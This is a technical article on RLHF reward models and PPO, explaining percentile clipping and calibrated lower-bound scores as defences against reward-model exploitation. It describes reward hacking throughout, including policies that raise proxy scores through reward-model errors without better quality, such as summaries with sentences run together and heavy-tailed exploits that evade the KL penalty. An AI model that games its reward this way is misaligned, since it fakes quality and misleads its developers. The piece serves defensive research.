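# Percentile-based reward clipping and calibrated lower-bound scores as defences against reward-model exploitation

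## How a reward model's score trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good response but people can say which of two responses is better, as with summaries or advice. The process usually has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example responses written by people. They then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask labellers which one they prefer, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its responses higher scores.

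The language model being trained is called the policy, and a frozen copy of it from the start of reinforcement learning, the last training step, is called the reference policy. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, called the proxy score because it only stands in for the response's true quality. Reinforcement learning has no other information about quality, so when the reward model overrates some kind of response, training makes that kind more common. Percentile clipping and lower-bound scoring both change the score before training uses it, and judging them requires knowing what kind of number the score is.

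### What the preference loss fixes and what it leaves free

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and puts the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, rewrites each strength as the exponential of a score, $p = e^r$, which gives

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

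For a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeller's actual choice:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score for a cooking question and subtracting 50 from every score for a coding question would not change the loss on any pair. The score therefore has no natural zero, and a 3 on one prompt does not necessarily mark a better response than a 2 on another. Developers choose a zero by convention. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*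 (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes adding a constant so that the labellers' own demonstrations score 0 on average.

The score has no upper limit either. The loss is 0.31 when the preferred response scores 1 higher than the other, 0.049 when it scores 3 higher and 0.0025 when it scores 6 higher, but no finite gap brings the loss to zero. Where labellers disagree about similar pairs, the loss penalises too large a gap, and a difference of 1 then corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring response. Where labellers all agree, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so in practice the gap keeps growing until training ends, usually after a single pass through the data.

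Score ranges therefore differ from one reward model to the next. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts, with reward models of three sizes trained on the same data with the same settings. Averaged over four random seeds, the highest score was 8.3 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 6.0 for the 2.8-billion model and 11.8 for the 6.9-billion model. A fixed cap of 7 would lower the top scores from the smallest and largest models but, in a typical run, would not affect the middle one, which is a good reason to set bounds by percentile.

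### One response on its way through PPO

In the last step of RLHF the policy $\pi$ does not simply maximise the proxy score. The standard objective subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, where $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. A larger coefficient $\beta$ penalises this divergence more heavily.

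This objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of a response is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use this formula to reweight sampled responses, as an idealised stand-in for training. Adding a constant to all scores for one prompt changes neither these probabilities nor the Bradley-Terry loss, so only differences between those scores matter. Huang and colleagues and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) both used $\beta = 0.05$. At this value, one extra point multiplies a response's odds against another response to the same prompt by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Real training stops far short of the exact solution, but the figure gives an idea of how much a one-point error in the score can matter.

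Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) moves towards this solution in small steps. The policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in better-than-expected responses more likely. In an invented example, a response has four tokens, the last of which marks the end of the text. Its proxy score is 2.0, and $\beta$ is 0.05.

| Token | $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | Reward | Critic's prediction | Advantage |
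|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.010 | 1.2 | 0.69 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.005 | 1.3 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.030 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| 4 (end) | 0.1 | 2.0 − 0.005 = 1.995 | 1.6 | 0.40 |

Only the last token's reward includes the proxy score. Every token's reward includes its share of the KL penalty, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio in the second column. The penalty slightly raises token 2's reward because the policy gives that token a lower probability than the reference policy does. The four rewards add up to 1.96.

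The critic is another network, which Huang and colleagues initialise with the reward model's weights. At each token it predicts the total reward still to come, and it is trained by regression on the actual totals. Its predictions $V_t$ serve as a baseline for computing a surprise at each token, $\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$, where $r_t$ is now the reward in the third column and $V$ is zero after the end. At the last token the surprise is 1.995 − 1.6 = 0.395. The advantage of a token is its own surprise plus all later ones, each multiplied by $\lambda$ once for every step ahead. Here $\lambda$ is 0.95, as in Huang and colleagues' settings. All four advantages are positive, so the update raises the probability of all four tokens. If the critic had predicted 3 at every token, the same response with the same score would have had negative advantages and become less likely. Many implementations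 also standardise the advantages over the batch, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, so the weight of one response depends on the scores of the others.

PPO reuses each batch for several gradient steps, four in Huang and colleagues' set-up, and needs a limit on how far those steps go. For each token it computes the ratio $\rho_t$ between the token's current probability and its probability when the policy generated the batch. It then maximises the average over tokens of

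$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. On the first step every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. Once a token with a positive advantage has become more than 20% likelier, the expression goes flat and the token contributes no further gradient. The same happens once a token with a negative advantage has lost more than 20% of its probability. In all other cases, including that of a token that has moved in the wrong direction, the ordinary gradient applies.

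Ratio clipping is different from reward clipping, though readers often confuse the two. Ratio clipping limits how far one batch can move a token's probability, but it doesn't change the advantage or the score used to compute it. Reward clipping changes the score before the algorithm computes the advantage. Under ratio clipping, an overrated response keeps its positive advantage, so the probability of each of its tokens can rise by roughly 20% in one batch and then rise further in the next, because the ratio compares the policy with a recent version of itself and not with the reference policy. The total change over many batches is therefore not limited in the same way. Huang and colleagues trained on a million responses in batches of 512, which makes about 1,950 batches.

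Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm popular for reasoning tasks, has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the response's score, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The clipped objective uses the same advantage for every token in a response, and the KL penalty is usually a separate term in the loss.

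### When the score rises and quality falls

Reward-model exploitation, also called reward hacking or overoptimisation, occurs when a policy raises its proxy score through the reward model's errors without improving true quality. This happened in two of Huang and colleagues' runs with 1-billion-parameter models. The policies drifted far from the reference policy, to KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and scored higher than the other runs even after the KL penalty. But GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The summaries contained whole sentences run together without spaces.

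Measuring this effect properly takes a great many human judgements at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They used PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

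As the proxy score kept rising, the gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell. The gold score fitted the curve $d(a - b \log d)$ under reinforcement learning and $d(a - b\,d)$ under best-of-n, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and at $e$ times that distance (about 2.7 times) the whole gain is gone. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ before testing it up to 60,000, so the later data tested a prediction. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their curves peaked later and higher.

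In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raised the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 and got a lower proxy score and a better win rate, as early stopping would also produce. If the penalty only limits how far the policy moves, then getting a higher gold score for the same amount of movement requires changing the score used for training.

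Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy score cannot explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. Gao and colleagues work through this case, in which the proxy score is the true score plus noise and the true score is also normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then still raises true quality, but by less than the proxy score rises. If the variances are equal, true quality rises half as much. The decline must therefore come from noise with a different distribution, or from errors that grow as the policy moves away from the responses on which the reward model was trained. Gao and colleagues think the second is mainly responsible. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

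The gold model in this design came from the same GPT-3 family as the proxies, so the relation between their errors may differ from that between a reward model's errors and people's judgements. The design also cannot capture labellers who choose responses that merely look right. But the same pattern has appeared with newer models and other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it for rewards that grade a response against a written list of criteria. In a medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined while the proxy climbed to 72%. Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, but used best-of-n and reweighting instead of training a policy. In their experiments, the peak gold gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root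 rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so adding preference data raises the peak slowly.

Training on a flawed scoring system does not always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true score plus a constant is wrong everywhere but still ranks all responses correctly, so best-of-n selection with it cannot produce a systematic decline. Errors do harm when they fall on the responses that optimisation favours, which are those with high scores. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore goes too far in presenting decline as the eventual result of too much training on any flawed scoring system.

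Both defences change the proxy score before it is used to train the language model. Percentile clipping sets a cap and a floor at chosen percentiles of the scores in a sample, then replaces any proxy score outside that range with the nearest bound. A calibrated lower-bound score replaces the proxy score with a deliberately low estimate of true quality. This estimate falls as the reward model's uncertainty rises, and developers have checked it against held-out labelled data.

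## How percentile clipping works and what one extreme score does to a PPO update

Percentile clipping takes one round of preparation before reinforcement learning starts and one extra line of code during it. With a floor at the 5th percentile and a cap at the 95th, the procedure is:

1. Draw a sample of training prompts and generate responses to them with the reference policy, at the sampling temperature that training will use.
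2. Score every response with the finished reward model.
3. Sort the scores. The floor $L$ is the value with 5% of the scores below it, and the cap $U$ is the value with 95% below it.
4. Freeze $L$ and $U$ for the whole run.
5. During training, replace each proxy score $r$ with $r' = \min(\max(r, L),\, U)$.
6. Put $r'$ into the last token's reward, subtract every token's KL penalty and compute advantages as usual.

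Statisticians call the replacement in step 5 winsorising. Every response stays in the batch, and only the extreme scores change.

The sample in step 2 should contain only valid scores. Huang and colleagues read the score at the token that marks the end of the text, because reward-model training fits the network's output only there. At earlier tokens the outputs were almost always negative, and in one example they fell to −7.0 before a final score of 0.65. A response cut off by the length limit has no end token and so no valid score. Huang and colleagues give it a fixed −1, which should be left out of the percentile sample. During training, the −1 should be assigned after clipping, because a floor above −1 would otherwise weaken the penalty.

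The KL penalty also has to come after the clip. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) uses this order in its recommended version of PPO, normalising the scores, clipping them and then adding the penalty. Suppose the cap is 1.5 and a response has a score of 12 and a KL penalty of 5. Clipping first gives 1.5 − 5 = −3.5. Clipping last reduces 12 − 5 = 7 to 1.5, the same reward the response would get with no KL penalty, so the policy could drift this far from the reference policy without lowering its reward.

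### Ten scores, one of them far too high

Suppose the reference sample gave a floor of −1.5 and a cap of 1.5, and a training batch contains ten responses, one of which the reward model scores far too high. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that the critic predicts zero for every response, the KL penalty is negligible, and each response has a single advantage, which PPO standardises over the batch.

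| Score | Advantage without cap | Advantage with cap of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | −0.66 | −1.71 |
| −0.8 | −0.55 | −1.21 |
| −0.4 | −0.44 | −0.70 |
| −0.1 | −0.36 | −0.32 |
| 0 | −0.33 | −0.19 |
| 0.2 | −0.27 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | −0.19 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | −0.11 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | −0.05 | 1.08 |
| 12 | 2.95 | 1.71 |

The raw scores have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 3.66, so the outlier's advantage is (12 − 1.2)/3.66 = 2.95. (The table follows Huang and colleagues' code, which divides by $n$ to compute the variance. Dividing by $n-1$ gives 2.80.) The outlier pulls the mean above 1.0, the score of the best ordinary response, so that response gets an advantage of −0.05. All nine ordinary responses have negative advantages, so PPO makes them all less likely, even the good ones.

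The cap lowers the mean to 0.15 and the standard deviation to 0.79. Four of the nine ordinary responses now have positive advantages, and the gap in advantage between the best and worst of the nine grows from 0.60 to 2.79. The numbers are the same for GRPO if all ten responses answer one prompt.

The outlier still has the largest advantage in the batch, 1.71, so PPO raises its probability more than that of any other response. Clipping can make two scores equal, but it can't reverse their order. A cap of 1.0 would have tied the outlier with the best ordinary response, and a cap of 0.5 would have tied it with three ordinary responses. If the outlier is actually the worst of the ten responses, no cap will make PPO treat it that way. The cap only reduces its lead over the best ordinary response, here from 11 points to half a point. At $\beta = 0.05$, even half a point multiplies a response's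 odds in the exact solution by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

### What standardising the advantages changes

Some implementations don't standardise advantages. In this example, they would use the raw scores as advantages. The outlier would then have a weight of 12, or 71% of the total absolute weight in the batch, and the update would push too strongly towards it. The responses that scored 0.2 to 1.0 would still have positive advantages of normal size.

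Standardisation limits an outlier's advantage but shrinks the differences between the other responses' advantages. Among $n$ values, none can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from the mean, which is 3 for ten values. If the outlier had scored 1,200 instead of 12, its advantage would have risen only from 2.95 to 3.00. The nine ordinary responses would each have had an advantage of about −0.33, so the update would have reflected almost none of the reward model's ranking of them.

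When PPO standardises only a few scores together, one extreme score mainly shrinks the differences between the other responses' advantages. In a large batch, the main harm is that the extreme score itself gets too much weight. A cap helps with both. Suppose a batch of 512, the size Huang and colleagues used, has one score of 12 and 511 scores spread like the nine ordinary ones. The standard deviation is then only 0.86. A response that scores 1.0 has an advantage of 1.13, not far below the 1.47 it would have without the outlier, but the outlier's own advantage is 13.9.

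The example is deliberately extreme, with the score of 12 nearly 18 standard deviations above the mean of the other nine. Huang and colleagues' largest reward model had a mean score of 4.8 on validation data, a standard deviation of 1.9 and a highest score of 11.8, only 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. Such outliers seem to be rare among ordinary responses, but they become more likely once a policy has found something that the reward model overrates. Zheng and colleagues plotted scores on held-out prompts at several points in a PPO run. The distribution kept its shape while training was stable and grew a long tail after the policy had collapsed into a few high-scoring patterns. This is a good reason to sample from the reference policy in step 1, since its scores predate the tail.

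### From the outlier to the critic and back

Standardising advantages does not protect the critic from an extreme score. In the PPO code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy's loss uses standardised advantages, but the critic's loss is the squared difference between its predictions and the raw returns (the total rewards that followed). If the critic predicts zero for all ten scores, the total squared error is 148.18, of which the outlier contributes 144, or 97%. The cap reduces the total by a factor of 23, to 6.43, of which the outlier contributes 2.25, or 35%.

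A critic with this loss learns mainly to predict the outlier. In the simplest case, it predicts the same value for all ten responses, and the value with the least squared error is the mean score, which is 1.2 without the cap and 0.15 with it. If the next batch contains the nine ordinary scores and no outlier, the critic trained without the cap gives all nine a negative raw advantage, from −2.4 to −0.2. The critic trained with the cap gives four of them a positive one. Standardising the advantages in the next batch would remove this error because it is the same for every response, but a real critic's errors also differ between prompts and between tokens, and standardising would not remove those differences.

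Fu and colleagues describe the same chain in their case for bounded rewards. Large rewards increase the variance of the returns, which makes the critic's regression harder, and its poor predictions then lead to unstable advantages and over-aggressive policy updates. They offer this as a hypothesis, and their loss curves are consistent with it, since the critic loss is steadier when the reward is bounded. They also prove that the variance of the return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ if every per-token reward is smaller than 1 in absolute value, where $\gamma$ is PPO's discount factor. The theorem requires $\gamma$ below 1, however, and Huang and colleagues set it to exactly 1, where the bound becomes infinite. Percentile clipping still limits the variance from the proxy score at any $\gamma$ up to 1, because a number that always lies between $L$ and $U$ has a variance of at most $(U-L)^2/4$.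 With bounds of −1.5 and 1.5, the proxy score can contribute a variance of at most 2.25, although the KL penalties add some of their own.

Many implementations, including Huang and colleagues', also limit how far the critic's prediction can move on one batch. Once a prediction has moved more than 0.2 towards its target, the gradient of its loss becomes zero. This slows the critic's movement towards outliers, but also towards ordinary targets. It doesn't affect the current batch's advantages, because PPO computes them before it updates the critic.

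### Why ratio clipping does not bound the advantage

Ratio clipping doesn't change the advantage, so its limit on the objective grows in proportion to the advantage. With an advantage of 12 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective for a token levels off at 1.2 × 12 = 14.4. If the advantage is negative, the objective has no lower limit as the policy makes the token more likely. At an advantage of −12 and a ratio of 3, the objective is −36.

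On the first gradient step, before the clip has any effect, plain gradient descent weights each response in proportion to its advantage. An outlier can move its own tokens' ratios well past 1.2 in that one step. The objective is flat there, so it provides no gradient to bring them back. Adam-family optimisers, which Huang and colleagues use, rescale the step as a whole, but the outlier still dominates its direction. It also dominates the direction under gradient clipping, which scales down the batch's whole gradient by one factor when its norm is too large.

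*On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (Garg, Zhanson and colleagues, 2021) measured PPO's gradients on eight simulated robot-control tasks. On the first step on each batch, extreme gradients became more frequent as training went on. Dividing each gradient by its advantage removed the extremes, so they came only from outliers in the advantages. On later steps, large probability ratios also produced extreme gradients. PPO's clipping offset these, but none of the standard clips limited the advantages. Clipping the advantages directly, with a threshold tuned for each task, improved performance on five of the eight.

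This applies only partly to language models, for two reasons. First, the extreme advantages in the robot tasks were mostly negative, apparently because the critic overestimated some states, whereas a response that the reward model overrates produces a positive advantage. Second, the ratios seem to matter less in RLHF. *Back to Basics* (2024) found that PPO's clip affected the loss less than 5% of the time for every dataset and base model tested, and that turning it off made no meaningful difference to learning. Because the clip rarely acts on ordinary batches, it isn't much of a defence against an extreme score.

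### Whose scores set the bounds

The example took its cap from a separate sample of reference responses. If the cap had come from the batch itself, the outlier would have largely determined it. The usual percentile calculation interpolates between neighbouring values, here 1.0 and 12, which puts the 95th percentile of these ten scores at 7.05. With that cap, the outlier's advantage would have been 2.87, hardly less than without a cap.

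Taking a larger sample from the current policy only delays this problem. If a policy has found an exploit that scores 12 points, and the cap follows the 95th percentile of its recent scores, the cap limits the exploit's reward to the range of ordinary scores while the exploit appears in 3% of responses. Once that share passes 5%, the cap rises to 12 and no longer reduces the exploit's reward. Training increases the share throughout because the exploit still ranks first after capping, but a frozen cap would not rise with it.

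Moving bounds are still common because they are usually used for stability. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (2024), a paper on image generators, subtracts a moving average from the reward, divides the result by its moving 90th percentile and caps it at 1. About a tenth of recent images reach the cap, however high the rewards have climbed. Fu and colleagues tested another moving bound, a clip at one standard deviation either side of the running mean. It did not stop exploitation in their PPO runs, but lowering a fixed ceiling raised the win rate.

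Freezing has a price of its own, since a successful policy's scores rise towards the cap. If the scores follow a normal distribution and training raises their mean without changing their spread, the share of responses above a frozen cap grows quickly:

| Rise in mean score | Above 95th-percentile cap | Above 99th-percentile cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% |
| 1 standard deviation | 26% | 9% |
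| 2 standard deviations | 64% | 37% |
| 3 standard deviations | 91% | 75% |

PPO can produce such rises. Huang and colleagues show two summaries of one Reddit post, one from the model before PPO that scores −3.4 and one from the model after PPO that scores 2.9, a rise of 3.3 of the reward model's standard deviations. This is a single post, so the average rise may be smaller. When all responses to a prompt reach the cap, they get the same clipped score. Only the KL penalty then distinguishes an excellent response from an exploit, and it favours whichever the reference policy was more likely to write.

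GRPO produces large updates from trivial reward differences when nearly all the responses in a group have reached the cap. If seven of eight responses sit at a cap of 1.5 and the eighth scores 1.4, standardisation gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65 and the others 0.38 each. The advantages would be the same if the eighth scored 1.499.

The clipping bounds can be the same for all prompts or set separately for each. Scores have no common zero across prompts, so ordinary responses to a cooking question might score between 3 and 5 and ordinary responses to a coding question between −4 and −1. A global cap of 2.5 would give all the cooking responses the same score, leaving the policy no signal about which is better. An overrated coding response could still score 3.5 points above the best ordinary one. Zheng and colleagues also argue that different data have different upper limits on reward,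 which supports separate bounds at least for each type of prompt.

Per-prompt bounds avoid the mismatch but require many reference responses to every prompt. A compromise is to subtract from each response's score the score of a reference response to the same prompt, then take percentiles of these centred scores across all prompts. Fu and colleagues centre scores this way, but their method uses a smooth curve instead of a hard clip. One method they compare it with estimates a percentile without many samples by fitting a normal distribution to the reference responses' scores and taking its 85th percentile, about one standard deviation above the mean.

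### Floors, filters and the order of normalisation

A cap alone is enough against overrated responses. A floor keeps a single terrible score from dominating the update and the critic's loss. *LongR* (2026), on reasoning over long documents, uses a reward that cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit. Adding a floor at −1 raised the overall benchmark result from 36.2% to 37.0%, with small gains in all five subsets. This is a modest improvement from one comparison. The drawback of a floor is that all responses scoring below it get the same reward, so a bad answer there is treated the same as complete gibberish. If the floor is the 5th percentile of the reference policy's scores, every degenerate response could fall below it, because that policy rarely writes gibberish.

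The training algorithm in *R1-Reward* (2025) discards outliers instead of clipping them, dropping any advantage more than three standard deviations from the mean. Because of the $\sqrt{n-1}$ limit, this rule can remove outliers only from batches of more than ten. It would not have helped in the ten-score example, where the outlier was 2.95 standard deviations from the mean. Discarding an overrated response removes its reward, which a cap does not do, but the rule would also discard a response that really was exceptional.

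Clipping can come before or after normalisation, and the order matters. If PPO standardises the ten scores first and then clips them at ±1, the outlier falls from 2.95 to 1, but the ordinary responses keep the squeezed, negative values in the table's middle column. By then the outlier has already inflated the standard deviation. Zheng and colleagues also normalise first, but they use a mean and standard deviation from the history of the run, which one new outlier hardly changes. Clipping the normalised score at $\pm\delta$ then has the same effect as clipping the raw score at $\delta$ standard deviations either side of the historical mean. As with any moving bound, the limits will rise if the policy's scores keep climbing.

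*Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first winsorises (clips) the advantages at symmetric thresholds, then divides them by a measure of spread based on the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Dividing that range by 1.349 gives the standard deviation if the data are normally distributed. For the ten scores, this estimate is 0.78 with or without the cap, because the outlier doesn't affect the quartiles. Without clipping, the ordinary responses would still have sensible advantages, but the outlier's would be about 15, so the method needs the clip as well.

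### How precisely a sample fixes the bounds

A percentile from a finite sample is an estimate. If the true percentile is $q$, each sampled score falls below it with probability $p$, so the share of $n$ scores that do has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Near $q$, moving the bound by a small amount changes that share by the amount times $f(q)$, the density of scores at that point. Dividing by the density converts the error in the share into an error in the bound:

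$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{f(q)}.$$

For standard normal scores and $n = 1{,}000$, this gives about 0.07 at the 95th percentile and 0.12 at the 99th. The error grows further into the tail because scores are sparser there, with only about ten of the 1,000 above the 99th percentile. Heavier tails increase the error. For a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, it is 0.31 standard deviations at the 99th percentile.

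For global bounds, developers can make these errors as small as they like by using a larger sample. A percentile sample of 10,000 would add only 1% to the million responses in one of Huang and colleagues' PPO runs, and it would reduce the errors for normally distributed scores to 0.02 and 0.04 standard deviations. For per-prompt bounds with eight responses to a prompt, the 95th percentile lies between the two highest scores, and the formula is unreliable because it assumes a large sample. Fitting a normal distribution gives a better estimate if the scores are close to normal, with an error of about 0.44 standard deviations for the 85th percentile.

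### Tight or loose

Sampling error slightly favours a tight cap over a loose one, but the error is small compared with the distance between them. The 95th and 99th percentiles of a normal distribution are 0.68 standard deviations apart, about six times the larger of their two sampling errors at $n = 1{,}000$. How the cap treats good and overrated responses matters more. A tight cap leaves less to gain from an exploit, but it gives more of the good responses the same score, and policies reach it sooner. A loose cap preserves the ranking at the top for longer, which is useful only if the reward model ranks responses correctly there.

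A tight cap can also amplify noise when standardisation follows. In the ten-score example, the cap made the differences among ordinary responses 4.6 times as large, which helps only if those differences reflect quality. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often four reward models gave nearly equal scores to equally good answers, meaning scores within 10% of the spread for that prompt. One of their baselines clipped the 20% of scores in the tails. For a reward model called GRM, clipping lowered the rate from 41% to 34% and made the model slightly worse at separating good answers from bad ones. For the other three models, the rate changed by about two points in either direction, which is close to the measurement error. Clipping may have lowered GRM's rate by narrowing the spread and so magnifying the remaining differences, but the researchers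 did not test that explanation.

Zheng and colleagues recommend combining a loose clip with other constraints on the policy, mainly the KL penalty. In their runs, looser clips let the policy change more and reach higher proxy scores late in training. But higher proxy scores did not mean better human ratings, so they had no easy way to find the best bound. Training with a very tight clip, at 0.3 standard deviations, looked stable for a while, but the metrics they watched for warning signs kept rising, which they took to mean that the policy would still collapse later.

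The width of the interval may also matter little when something else limits exploitation of the reward model. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested five fixed intervals, ranging from [0, 2] to [−10, 10], and no clipping, on school mathematics problems. Accuracy stayed between 52% and 58% with no trend. The reward model in that set-up keeps learning alongside the policy, so an exploit may not last long enough for clipping to matter. When the reward model is frozen, the result can depend heavily on how much there is to exploit. In Viswanathan and colleagues' training runs, clipping did well when 10% of the preference data rewarded an irrelevant style, and badly when 20% did.

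## What the mathematics says about bounded rewards and heavy tails

How much a policy can gain from a reward model's errors depends on how rare its highest scores are. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, called the optimum from here on, makes this precise. Written out in full for one prompt, it is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

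The constant $Z$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, is an average over the reference policy's responses. At $\beta = 0.5$, a response that scores 15 points above another counts $e^{30}$ times as much in that average, or about ten trillion times. The KL penalty can keep the trained policy from favouring the higher-scoring response only if the reference policy is more than $e^{30}$ times less likely to write it than the other.

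### How a heavy tail gets round the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed score distributions, in which the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. If the reference policy's scores have such a tail, policies exist with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

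The proof constructs the policy by raising the total probability of responses scoring above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. It multiplies the probability of each of those responses by the same factor and scales the other probabilities down slightly to compensate. The average score rises by at least about $c$, because a share $c/t$ of the responses now score more than $t$. The KL divergence is roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of the scaling factor. For a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so raising the threshold brings the divergence towards zero while the gain remains.

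The table applies this with $c = 10$ to two invented score distributions. The probability of exceeding $t$ is $1/t^3$ in the heavy-tailed distribution and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed one. KL divergence is in nats (natural-log units).

| Tail | Threshold | New share above it | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/t^3$ | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| $1/t^3$ | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
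| $e^{-t}$ | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| $e^{-t}$ | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10.0 |

In the second row, 99.999% of the policy's output has the same distribution as before, up to a tiny rescaling, so true quality can hardly have changed unless it also has extreme values. Kwa and colleagues prove this when true quality is light-tailed and the reward model's errors make the proxy score heavy-tailed. As the KL divergence goes to zero, the average proxy score can go to infinity while average quality ends up no higher than the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

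The result carries over from distributions of scores to language models because a response's score depends only on its finished text. A policy can multiply the probabilities of all responses with the same score by the same factor, which adds no KL divergence beyond that needed to change the score distribution. This part of the argument doesn't require the reward model's error to be independent of true quality.

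The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With a heavy tail, $Z$ is infinite at every $\beta$, so the objective has no maximum and many policies achieve very large values. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the score and the KL divergence, which might still improve quality. They are more worried about set-ups that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target by adjusting $\beta$ during the run. In these set-ups, a policy with an already large score gains more by making its exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good.

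### What light tails guarantee

With light tails, a limit on KL divergence does limit the average score, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. Suppose also that the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, that true quality and the error are both light-tailed, and that true quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimum's average true quality then grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero.

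This result depends mainly on the error being independent of true quality. If the proxy score is $V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality and $X$ is the error, the weight $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ is $e^{V/\beta}$ times $e^{X/\beta}$. When $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor has the same average at every level of quality, so it cancels. The optimum then favours good responses exactly as strongly as it would with a perfect reward model. It also favours large errors, but these do not reduce true quality.

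Selecting responses by a threshold gives the same contrast. Suppose we keep only responses whose proxy score exceeds $t$, and the score's errors are independent of quality. As $t$ grows, the average quality of the kept responses grows without limit if the errors have a sufficiently light tail, but approaches the average over all responses if the tail is sufficiently heavy. In the heavy-tailed case, if quality is light-tailed, a very high score is almost always due to the error alone.

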